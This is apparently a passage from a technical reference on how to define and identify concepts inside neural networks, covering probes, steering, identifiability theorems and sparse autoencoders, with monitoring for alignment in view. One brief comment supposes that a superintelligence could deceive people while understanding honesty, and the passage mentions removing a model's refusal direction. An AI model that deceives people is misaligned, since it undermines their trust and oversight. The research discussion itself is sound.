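In the causation test, erasure stopped the probe from finding the layout, but the classifier still got it right far more often than chance, apparently by using a different part of the representation. Erasing more directions damaged all the components together. Lovering and Pavlick caution that the erasure method may be at fault, since it removes only linear information. The scores describe image models from 2022 and have little bearing on current systems, but they illustrate that a representation can pass three reasonable tests for a concept and fail a fourth.

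*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, looks to behaviour instead. It suggests borrowing methods for studying animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what people mean by "concept". If models do differ in this way, a good score on a test designed for humans is weak evidence that a model has the human concept, because the model may have only some of the abilities that go together in people.

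### Seven requirements

The following list is this reference's own synthesis, but each item corresponds to a problem that researchers have run into.

### 1. Carrier

A definition has to specify what kind of mathematical object a concept is and how concepts combine. Without this, nobody can write a program that searches a network for its concepts. Wentworth's *The Pragmascope Idea* describes such a program, which would take a trained network and return the "things" in its picture of the world. He suggests ways to check the output, such as testing whether two networks with the same concepts predict the same things on new data, but he didn't yet know what data structure the program should return.

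A concept could be formalized in several ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, some psychologists think that people recognize a spoon by how close it is to spoons they remember, which suggests a set of stored examples and a measure of distance. Others emphasize theoretical knowledge, such as knowing that a virus causes the runny nose in flu, which suggests a causal graph. *Distinctively Human* quotes Shea's view that a concept is a label in working memory that gives access to a body of information but can be combined independently of it. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) favours programs. People can use "addition" as a single named unit without going back to counting, much as a programmer calls a function.

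Simple definitions tend to fail when concepts are combined. Suppose a concept is a vector and combining concepts means adding their vectors. Then "the user overrules the assistant" and "the assistant overrules the user" have the same sum, so a designer who wants to retarget an AI at the first can't express it. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their tests wouldn't detect this problem, because the tests combine concepts only by conjunction, where order doesn't matter.

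### 2. Reading

Monitors need a rule that maps an internal state to the value of a concept. The concept identifier in *Translating between Latent Spaces* is such a rule, but almost any function qualifies as one. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell explain why this is a problem in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Children can often learn a word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. If a child's visual input has a million bits, and any yes-or-no function of those bits could be the meaning of a word, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings, and the child would need 2^1,000,000 bits to pick one. So the set of possible meanings must be vastly smaller than the set of functions.

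The ten-cell world has the same problem on a smaller scale. If all 2²⁰⁰ yes-or-no functions of the 200 object-centric states are candidates, labelling one state gives no information about any other. After 199 labels, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last state. People who label examples of deception are worse off, because they will never see most of the states a model can be in. The definition therefore has to rule out most functions before anyone provides a label.

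### 3. Changing

Steering and retargeting require setting a concept to a new value while leaving other concepts alone. Being able to read a concept accurately doesn't guarantee that a method can do this. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for these four concepts in two small language models. Most sparse-autoencoder features responded to only one concept, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. The concepts looked well separated by the usual measures, but steering the top feature for one concept often changed several others. The effects of different features barely interacted, so a lack of interaction doesn't guarantee selective control either.

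"Leaving other concepts alone" also needs a definition. In the ten-cell state (7, 7, −1), the red circle is hidden behind a blue one in cell 7. Moving the blue pair to cells 3 and 4 while keeping the red circle in place makes the red circle visible, so no intervention can make this move and preserve both "red location" and "red is hidden". The definition therefore has to distinguish unwanted side effects from consequences that ought to follow.

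### 4. Sameness

Two researchers may describe one concept in different ways. Recording blue velocity as 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1 makes no real difference, but it is harder to tell which differences are harmless when several concepts share a space. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) analyses a case in which the expected label for an input x is the inner product of x with Uβ. The columns of the matrix U are directions in the input space, and β holds the weight that a task gives to each direction. For any rotation R,

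(UR)(Rᵀβ) = Uβ

so the rotated directions UR, with suitably adjusted weights, give exactly the same predictions as U. Under suitable conditions, the data fix the subspace that the directions span, but not the directions themselves. This is a limited form of identifiability, the property that the data and stated assumptions fix the latent variables up to a known, harmless set of relabelings.

Whether rotating concept directions is harmless depends on how they are used. Suppose one researcher uses two perpendicular unit directions, u₁ and u₂, and a colleague uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. To raise "the first concept" by 1, the researcher adds u₁ to the activations, while the colleague adds (u₁ + u₂)/√2. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives this kind of ambiguity as a reason to doubt that extracted concepts will work in downstream tasks. If two laboratories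 each have a "deception" direction, a safety test of one applies to the other only if the definition establishes that they are the same concept.

### 5. Translation

People give instructions in terms of their own concepts, so a definition has to establish when a human concept corresponds to a concept in the AI. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Alice and Bob listening to a story in which a fox jumps. Both update a variable in their own world-model, but the two models may work quite differently inside. They want a class of variables rich enough for most everyday words, small enough for people to learn words from a few examples, and equivalent in some sense across minds in the same environment. *Natural Latents* connects the last requirement to the problem of indeterminacy popularized by the philosopher W. V. Quine, which is that agreement between two models' predictions doesn't settle how their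 parts correspond.

*Translating between Latent Spaces* has a formula for the ideal case. Let M₁ and M₂ be the functions that turn a history of observations into a state of each model, and let f₁ read the concept in the first model. If M₂ is invertible, then

f₂(z) = f₁(M₁(M₂⁻¹(z)))

reads it in the second. One recovers the observations from the second model's state, feeds them to the first model and reads the concept there. This requires the second model to lose no information, which the post admits is a strong assumption. If the second model stores only the current display, a history with the blue pair moving left and one with it moving right can lead to the same state. The function f₂ would then have to return both −1 and 1.

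An AI and a person will each keep information that the other discards, so a useful definition also has to handle concepts that only partly match. Sometimes the human concept will be the one that lacks something. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages aren't adequate for describing machine concepts and proposes coining new words for them.

### 6. Reference

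The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as mental representations that refer to things in the world. A goal needs this connection, since someone who wants to keep a diamond safe cares about the diamond, not a variable in a model. In the colour experiment, all or nearly all of the daxes in the harshest training sets were red, so a model that had learned "red" would have labelled them almost perfectly. Only images that show the shape without the colour, or the colour without the shape, can reveal what its concept refers to.

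A concept can also be active when the thing it refers to is absent. Lovering and Pavlick point out that someone who thinks "if it were raining" is thinking about rain when it isn't raining. If a definition equates a concept with a detector for its object, a deception monitor built on it will go off whenever the model reads a novel about a con man. Finally, the pointers problem includes concepts like "ghost" that refer to nothing. A definition has to allow "no match" as a result, or the AI will receive the nearest available substitute as its goal.

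### 7. Tolerance

The conditions in a definition will rarely hold exactly, so people who rely on it need to know how much difference a small violation makes. Wentworth and Lorell tested this on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, and each run's cluster label contained about 1.57 bits of information. They treated each label as a natural latent, which here means that the four measurements are independent of one another within each cluster, and that any three of them are enough to estimate the label with high confidence. Given the size of the departures from these conditions, someone who knew one run's label would have at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the other's, depending on which label they knew. The measured uncertainty was 0.22 bits, so the two sets of clusters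 matched fairly well.

However, these limits assume that both runs make the same predictions about new flowers. Their predictions differed somewhat, and the authors didn't know how to account for that. A later comment under *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theory still isn't robust when agreement on observations is only approximate, though it mentions partial workarounds. This matters for alignment because a person and an AI will never agree on every prediction.

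A pointer can also become wrong when the model learns. Suppose a model of the ten-cell world learns that the blue pair sometimes stops, and gives blue velocity a third value, 0. If someone had specified "moving right" as "velocity is not −1", the pointer was correct when velocity had only two values, but now it also picks out a pair that is standing still.

### Cases for testing a definition

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that work on natural latents relies on a few examples, such as dogs and ideal gases, and very rarely discusses "friendship" or "goodness". Its author proposes a fixed set of cases to try on each new piece of theory, much as programmers test software:

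- balls in general, and a particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- an enclosed volume of ideal gas
- dogs in general, and a particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The author leaves out verbs, adjectives, relations such as causality, and mathematics, and expects the list to be too short anyway.

Some concepts would cause trouble for many definitions. One can learn "ball" by comparing lots of objects, but there is only one Bluey, so a definition based on clusters of similar things doesn't obviously cover it. Concepts can also overlap, as with an orange, which is a fruit and also a passable ball. A gas is easier, because a few quantities such as temperature summarize a huge number of molecules, and one can measure those quantities in any reasonably large part of the container. Monogamy has no such physical summary. A monogamous couple and a non-monogamous one may look identical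 at any given moment, because the difference lies in what they have agreed and how they behave over years. People don't even agree on what a correct definition of consciousness would have to match.

One commenter observes that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats vary physically but are all things one person can sit on, and worries that this makes "chair" a less natural concept than "dog". The definition of "chair" does have to mention human bodies, but facts about bodies and furniture still determine whether something is a chair. Another commenter notes that dogs tend to group objects by size and texture, whereas people favour shape, so which concepts are useful may depend on an agent's goals. The post's author agrees that different agents will have different concepts, but hopes that some are so useful that nearly all agents will acquire them.

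### Concepts that carry a value judgment

A third commenter suggests honesty, because so much alignment work depends on it. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but the commenter wouldn't call that person dishonest, seemingly because honesty applies to communication and people don't think of ants as agents they communicate with. A superintelligence might see people the same way. It could then understand the human concept of honesty perfectly well and still deceive people without counting that as dishonest. Someone else says that in war, luring enemies into a trap with a white flag seems worse than feeding false information to a spy. Both sides want surrender to remain possible, and whoever uses the flag as a lure abuses a signal they have agreed on.

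Another reply is that the meaning of "honesty", like that of "pest", "contamination" and "flourishing", includes a judgment of good or bad. Ambushes in war are sometimes good, so on this view they are at most an edge case of dishonesty, however closely they resemble it otherwise.

If that is right, two people can agree on every physical fact about a rabbit and still disagree about whether it is a pest. A definition modelled on "ideal gas" can't work here, because it has no place for the person judging. One could add a second argument:

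pest(x, s) = 1 if x is an animal or plant and s judges its presence to be bad

Once s is a particular gardener, whether something is a "pest" is as factual as whether it is a "chair". An AI could learn to predict the gardener's judgments, and the seven requirements would apply to "pest" as they do to a physical concept. Choosing s is the hard part. If the AI uses its own judgment, "dishonest" will exclude any deception that the AI considers justified. If it uses a person's judgment, it can change the answer by misleading that person.

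A developer could instead avoid that judgment with a descriptive rule, such as "never tries to make anyone believe what it thinks is false". The rule still depends on definitions of "try" and "believe", but facts about the AI and its audience would settle each case. It would also forbid bluffing at poker, so the developer would have to list exceptions. Deciding which deceptions to allow requires the same judgment the rule was supposed to avoid.

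## Concepts as directions in activation space, and whether they are unique

Most research on the internals of language models treats a concept as a direction in activation space. If formality is a direction, then pushing the activations along it makes the text more formal, and measuring how far they already lie along it shows how formal the text is. To point at a concept such as "what the user intends", a designer needs to know which direction represents it, but the same data often fit many different sets of directions.

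### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as directions. The idea began with word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. For some relations, the difference between the vectors of two related words is about the same across pairs, as with "man" and "woman" and "king" and "queen".

Park and colleagues (2023) gave the hypothesis its first formal statement for large language models. In their set-up, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates, a model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). Every possible next word y has a vector γ(y), and

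Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

A direction represents a yes-or-no attribute, such as the next word being female, only if adding a positive multiple of the direction to the context vector makes that attribute more probable.

The formula also exposes a problem. Multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose. Since

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀγ

all the probabilities stay the same. The angles do not. If A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular concepts end up 45 degrees apart in a model that behaves exactly as before. So it means little to say that two concepts are perpendicular until someone has fixed the coordinates. Park and colleagues fix them with what they call a causal inner product. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits their framework with connecting three versions of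 the hypothesis, in which a concept is a subspace, something a linear probe can read, or something an intervention can change.

There is plenty of evidence for linear structure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes studies from 2023 that found linear representations of places and dates, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. It also reports an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every model with the same output distribution.

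A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than d concepts if their directions are only almost perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarizes, networks use many such directions, with some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even under the stricter requirement that a linear function can recover each feature. This requirement is separate from the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions.

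### Steps, probes and subspaces

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A concept might be a displacement that one adds to the activations, or a probe that one multiplies with them to get a number. It might also be one of the terms Wᵢ in a sum h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, or a subspace with several dimensions.

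A computer stores both a displacement and a probe as a list of d numbers, but the two lists change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we multiply the first of two coordinates by ten. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) because it has to give the same reading as before, so the two now point in very different directions.

In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between two sets of activations and used it in two ways. They added it to the activations, where its length affects the outcome, and they scaled it to unit length and removed that component from the activations, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and they reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both steps but argue that they use different objects, so the success of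 one doesn't automatically support a claim about the other.

They propose that researchers state which coordinate changes they regard as harmless. Invertible affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) preserve subspaces but not angles. Similarities, which can rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale the space, preserve angles but not lengths. Isometries preserve both. A researcher who reports the cosine between two concept directions therefore assumes that only similarities are harmless.

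In some parts of a model, the angle between two directions is arbitrary. An attention layer compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking inner products, so one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and cancel its effect by changing the keys. This can change the angles between directions in query space without changing what the model does. Some position encodings allow fewer such changes, but still enough to make these angles arbitrary. The changes don't affect the residual stream, the running total that the layers read from and add to, where researchers more often look for concepts.

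Even the ten-cell world has a gap between a probe and a displacement. In the cell-by-cell model, the function f₂ read the blue pair's direction of motion by checking which codes were present, but adding up the ten coordinates is easier. In every state that can occur, the sum is 9 if the blue pair is moving right and 5 if it is moving left. (The sums are 4 + 4 + 1 and 2 + 2 + 1 when the red circle is visible, and 5 + 4 and 3 + 2 when it is hidden.) A linear probe with ten equal weights therefore reads the concept perfectly.

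But no single displacement reverses the pair's direction in every state. Reversing it means subtracting 2 from each of the two cells the pair occupies, and those cells differ from state to state. Steering along the probe's direction would instead subtract 0.4 from all ten cells. The sum would fall from 9 to 5 and the probe would classify the pair as moving left, but the state would contain values like 3.6 and −0.4, which aren't codes for anything.

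### Days of the week

The best-known exception to the hypothesis is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days and the months as circles and use these circles in their computations.

In an idealized version, the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97) and Saturday at about (−0.22, −0.97). Going from Monday to Wednesday requires adding about (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Saturday to Monday requires adding about (1.22, 0.97). Both steps mean "two days later", but they are different vectors, so one direction isn't enough. A rotation by two sevenths of a turn works from every starting day.

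Yao and colleagues point out that this exception doesn't refute linearity in general. The days still lie in a two-dimensional linear subspace, and remain in one under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so only the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis fails. Later research studies curved arrangements more broadly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley on how such "representation manifolds" arise.

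### Affine subspaces

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use a definition with room for more than one dimension. They assume that each observation X, such as an image, comes from a vector Z in a latent space through an unknown function, X = f(Z). A concept is a linear map A from the latent space to a space with fewer dimensions. An observation has value b for that concept if

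AZ = b

The solutions of this equation form an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that doesn't have to pass through the origin.

If A has one row, the concept is an atom. Redness could be an atom a, with ⟨a, Z⟩ = b for images whose object is red to degree b. "Small dark red object" has two rows, one for redness with a high value and one for size with a low value. In the object-centric ten-cell model, blue velocity is the atom (0, 0, 1). For the days of the week, A would pick out the plane of the circle and b would be a point in that plane. But the definition doesn't restrict b to the circle, so it also allows the centre, b = (0, 0), which isn't a day.

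Real concepts are seldom exact, so Rajendran and colleagues also allow for noise. If p(z) is the ordinary distribution of latent vectors, then the examples that somebody collects for an atom a with value b have a distribution proportional to

p(z) q(b − ⟨a, z⟩)

where q is a density centred on zero. Someone collecting pictures of dark red objects would mostly get vectors near the right surface, plus a few that are some distance away.

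### Regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is a different geometric account, in which the dimensions are meaningful features, such as hue and brightness, and a concept is a region. This suits categories like "red", which cover a range of values. Any yes-or-no function picks out some region, so the theory needs a restriction on shape. Gärdenfors expects natural concepts to be convex, meaning that if two shades are red, every shade between them is red.

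Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, looked for this kind of organization in 1,697 vision models. They ran eight standard image collections through the models and recorded the activations just before the final classification step. Concepts tended to form compact clusters, whose centres one can read as prototypes. In a model they examined closely, flower pictures from two collections landed in the same area, although the model had never been trained directly on either. One axis separated cats from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. These more detailed observations come from plots that reduce 2,048 dimensions to a few, which can make clusters look tidier than they are.

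Assigning objects to the nearest prototype also depends on how distance is measured. Take prototypes at (0, 0) and (3, 3) and an object at (2, 0), which is closer to (0, 0). Multiplying the first coordinate by ten moves the prototypes to (0, 0) and (30, 3) and the object to (20, 0), which is closer to (30, 3). The change of units has changed the object's category. A convex region stays convex under this rescaling, but the nearest prototype can change. Gärdenfors can use human judgments of similarity to set the scale, but there is no such guide for a neural network's coordinates.

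### Two explanations of the same activations

Squires and Ravikumar's *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* turns the question of uniqueness into a question about statistics. Let Z be the space of a network's activations, which they call the feature space, and let C be a concept space. An extractor h takes a point in Z and returns the values of the concepts. An edit f_c changes those values, for example by setting one of them to zero. To apply the edit to the network, one extracts the concepts, edits them, and converts the result back:

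f_z = h⁻¹ ∘ f_c ∘ h

This requires h to be invertible on the states it produces. The framework also assumes that the activations came from hidden concepts, which are drawn from an unknown distribution Q and mixed by an unknown function g, and that h is the inverse of g. Extracting the concepts means recovering Q and g from the activations alone.

The answer is sometimes ambiguous, even with unlimited data. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, which are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution. One explanation is that the coordinates are the concepts:

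c₁ = z₁, c₂ = z₂

Another is that the concepts lie along the diagonals:

c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, c₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density of z is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes doesn't change this density, so the diagonal concepts are also independent standard Gaussians. We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart, however much data we collect.

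The two choices of concepts give different results when a concept is edited. If the coordinates are the concepts, setting the first concept to zero at z = (1, 1) gives z = (0, 1). If the diagonals are the concepts, z = (1, 1) corresponds to c = (√2, 0), so setting the first concept to zero gives c = (0, 0), which is z = (0, 0). If the coordinates represent "deception" and "persuasion", someone who used the diagonal edit to delete only "deception" would delete both.

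Noise creates a further ambiguity. Squires and Ravikumar give an example with two features, u and v, that each occur half the time. Without noise, there could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. With noise, concept a could occur three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while concept b occurs the remaining quarter and always produces v. Both explanations fit the observed frequencies, but they differ on which concept is present when v occurs. The noiseless explanation leaves only one possibility, while under the noisy one a and b are equally likely.

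### Why sparse or non-Gaussian concepts help

The Gaussian example depends on the distribution being perfectly round. If each coordinate is instead uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the data fill a square and the diagonal concepts are no longer independent. When z₁ + z₂ is at its maximum, the point is in a corner of the square, so z₂ − z₁ must be zero. An analyst who assumes independent concepts can therefore rule out the diagonals.

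Sparsity also singles out the original axes. If at most one concept is active at a time, the data lie on the two axes. If the diagonals were the concept directions instead, the point (1, 0) would have concept values of about 0.71 and −0.71, so two concepts would be active at once.

Squires and Ravikumar have a general theorem that covers both cases. Consider the ways τ of rewriting the concept values. A rewriting can go unnoticed only if the new concepts still satisfy the assumptions about their distribution and some permitted mixing function can make up for the change. Call the sets that meet these conditions T(Q) and T(K). If

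T(Q) ∩ T(K) ⊆ G

then the data fix the concepts up to a rewriting in G. For independent concepts with unit variance and linear mixing, the intersection contains all rotations and reflections. Adding the assumption that at most one concept is Gaussian cuts it down to changes in the order of the concepts. (The paper mentions only reordering, but flipping the sign of a concept satisfies the assumptions too.)

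The sparse version is closer to what researchers do with language models. Let c be a concept vector with d entries, at most s of them nonzero, and let z = Gc, where each column of G is a concept direction. There can be more concepts than dimensions. If every set of 2s columns is linearly independent, and every combination of s concepts has positive probability, then the data determine the concepts up to their order and scale. The condition on 2s columns ensures that different concept vectors produce different z. If two produced the same z, their difference would have at most 2s nonzero entries and G would send it to zero, so some 2s columns would be linearly dependent. With s = 1, even a plane can contain any number of concept directions, as long as no two are parallel.

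The requirement about combinations matters because some features may always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate such features without extra assumptions. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on G, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but one can check whether a trained autoencoder meets the condition.

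### What labelled data can pin down

Other theorems replace sparsity with information about where the data came from. They differ in how much they leave undetermined:

| Data | Main assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled activations | Sparse concepts, linear mixing without noise | Order and scale |
| Datasets that people have filtered by concept | Concepts are linear in the latent space; the filtering noise is Gaussian | Order, scale and zero point |
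| Observations from labelled classes | Concepts are independent within a class; the classes differ enough | Order, and any invertible relabelling of each concept's values |
| Observations under different conditions | Conditions tilt the concept distribution in a particular way, and in enough directions | Any invertible affine map of the whole concept space |

The result for filtered data comes from Rajendran and colleagues. In the example with two Gaussian coordinates, suppose an extra dataset contains only the points where z₁ is close to 1. These points form a vertical stripe. Because z₁ is nearly constant along the stripe while both diagonal concepts vary substantially, the stripe is evidence that z₁ is a concept in its own right.

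For n atoms, the theorem needs n + 2 datasets, including an unfiltered one. The function f can be as complicated as one likes provided that it is invertible on its outputs and differentiable. The atoms have to be linearly independent. For any two atoms there has to be a dataset that someone filtered by one and not the other, and the datasets have to vary enough in the values they select. If a second model fits all the datasets, its concept maps Ã and latent function f̃ then satisfy

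Ã f̃⁻¹(x) = ΛPA(f⁻¹(x) + w)

where P reorders the atoms, Λ rescales them and w shifts them. Learning five concepts in a space with 1,000 dimensions would take seven datasets. Recovering the whole space would take about 1,000, so it pays to ask only for the concepts one needs.

In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also tried their approach on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, assuming that it already represented truthfulness linearly. Their steering method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing method they tried. It also disturbed the model more than that method did, raising the loss on ordinary text from 2.16 to 2.61. This test provides little evidence about the theorem, because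 nobody knew the true concept to compare with.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops the assumption that concepts are linear. It draws on the idea that children learn concepts by comparing things. Suppose sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the shark's concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's. It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

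To identify every concept that varies between classes, they need a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there has to be a group of classes in which exactly one class has the concept, while every other concept turns up somewhere in the rest of the group. Under this and some technical conditions, a recovered concept ẑᵢ is related to a true one by

ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i))

where π is a reordering and hᵢ is any invertible function. If all breeds of dog bark and are furry, no comparison between breeds will tell barking from furriness. The failure is contained, however. The theory still identifies whatever the available comparisons can separate, so one badly behaved concept doesn't ruin the rest.

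Without linearity, hᵢ can stretch the scale unevenly. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 on one analyst's scale might be a small step and a huge one on another's. Analysts can still find out which concept varies, but an instruction such as "increase honesty by one unit" would mean different amounts on different scales.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the Squires and Ravikumar framework to data collected under different conditions, such as environments, experimental interventions or inputs. They call a condition an attribute, a. In their running example, attributes shift the distribution of concepts according to

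p(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(⟨f(a), c⟩)

and an unknown invertible function turns c into the observation. They compare attributes by taking the logarithm of the ratio p(c | a)/p(c | a₀), which cancels everything the conditions have in common. If the differences f(a) − f(a₀) point in enough directions to span the concept space, the data determine the concepts up to an invertible affine map. If they span only part of the space, the data determine only the corresponding part of the concepts.

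An affine map can rotate and shear, so this result alone doesn't settle whether the concepts lie along the axes or the diagonals, though it does undo all the nonlinear distortion in the observations. Stronger assumptions, such as that concepts are independent under every condition and vary enough between conditions, make it possible to identify individual concepts.

Yi and colleagues also ask when two models that agree on the observed conditions must agree on new ones. In general they needn't, since f could take any value at an unobserved condition. But suppose we have data for ordinary text, formal text and legal text, and the effects of "formal" and "legal" on the log-density simply add up. Then two models that agree on those three conditions also agree on formal legal text. If the effects interact, we have to observe formal legal text itself.

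### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same dictionary twice

If a network has one true list of features and sparse autoencoders recover it, two autoencoders trained from different random starting points should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 dictionary entries, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

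The entries in each dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two dictionaries with an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity. An autoencoder has one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back, so they did the pairing twice, once with each set of vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time.

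Two dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. With seven more seeds for Pythia, on average about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically generated description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The closest feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of about 0.10, responded to word fragments. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to interpret.

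Overlap depends heavily on the training method. It fell as dictionaries got larger and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. An older autoencoder design, which penalizes total feature activity, was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies, which used the older design and smaller dictionaries, had reported that over 90% of features were shared in GPT-2.

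The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found, since a feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose report that Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), broke an autoencoder's features down into more specific ones by training a second autoencoder on them. Sometimes a general feature fails to activate on a case it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with "L" may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Someone using the general feature as a monitor would miss that case without any sign that something was wrong.

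Networks could still have a unique set of features despite these results. The sparse dictionary theorem describes the best possible solution with unlimited data, while training an autoencoder can stop at any of many local optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch to those local optima, though they say one might have expected the optima to overlap more. They also suggest that some features may be nonlinear, like the circle that represents the days of the week, and that each autoencoder splits them into linear pieces differently. Under either explanation, finding an interpretable feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself uses that feature as a unit.

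Researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more stable, such as by training two together and forcing them to agree. Reproducibility is still an issue in late 2026. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour doesn't guarantee it. Peng and colleagues (2025) recommend, in a paper's title, using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. That seems sensible for now, because a discovered feature is useful if it leads someone to notice a behaviour they can check by other means, even if training with another seed wouldn't have produced that feature.

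### The geometric definitions and the seven requirements

| Requirement | Direction | Affine subspace | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A vector; concepts combine by addition | A linear map and a value; concepts combine by stacking equations | A set of points; concepts combine by overlap |
| Reading | Inner product with a probe | Compute AZ | Check whether the point is inside |
| Changing | Add a displacement, if one displacement works everywhere | Move to a point with the new value, but there are many | Move into the region, but there are many points |
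| Sameness | Needs extra assumptions, such as sparsity | Proven for suitably filtered data | Depends on a choice of distance if prototypes define the region |
| Translation | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Reference | None | Connects to the data, but not to the world behind them | None |
| Tolerance | Few guarantees | Allows noisy examples, but assumes an exact model | Allows variation within a concept |

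The definitions work best for reading concepts. A linear function of ten coordinates has ten weights and a constant, so 11 well-chosen labelled states are enough to determine it. Determining an arbitrary function in the ten-cell world requires a label for nearly every state. The class of linear concepts is therefore small enough to learn from examples, but limiting the definition to that class may leave out concepts that aren't linear.

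Stacked equations can also express differences in order that are lost when vectors are added. Suppose a model has one linear map, A₁, for who does the overruling and another, A₂, for who gets overruled. Then "the user overrules the assistant" is A₁Z = user and A₂Z = assistant, and swapping the values gives "the assistant overrules the user". The definition permits this, but only experiments can show whether a given network has separate maps for the two roles.

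Changing a concept takes more than solving AZ = b, because infinitely many points satisfy the equation. The obvious choice is the point closest to the current state, but which point is closest depends on how one measures distance. In the cell-by-cell model, the closest point with a sum of 5 comes from subtracting 0.4 from every cell, which produces a meaningless state. The geometry also doesn't determine which points the network can reach or what it would do there, so finding out requires causal tests.

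None of the definitions connects a concept to anything outside the model and its data. They give no reason to prefer a direction for "the diamond is in the vault" over one for "the camera shows a diamond". They also can't give "no match" as an answer, because every labelled dataset yields some best-fitting direction, even if it is about something that doesn't exist, such as ghosts.

The theory is least developed for cases where its assumptions hold only approximately. The uniqueness theorems assume that two models agree exactly on an infinite amount of data, and Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case where no model in the assumed class fits the data. If concepts are only slightly non-Gaussian, the correct axes fit the data only slightly better than other axes do, and a finite sample may not be enough to find them. An edit along the wrong axes can still go as badly wrong as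 in the Gaussian case.

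## Concepts defined by what happens when they are changed

Some researchers build a causal test into the definition of a concept, because whether a network uses a direction found in its activations is a causal question. Under this definition, a network has the concept "sum of a and b" only if replacing the part of its state that supposedly holds the sum with the state for a different sum changes the output to match. The main formal version is causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined for causal models in 2019 and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks.

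### An interchange intervention step by step

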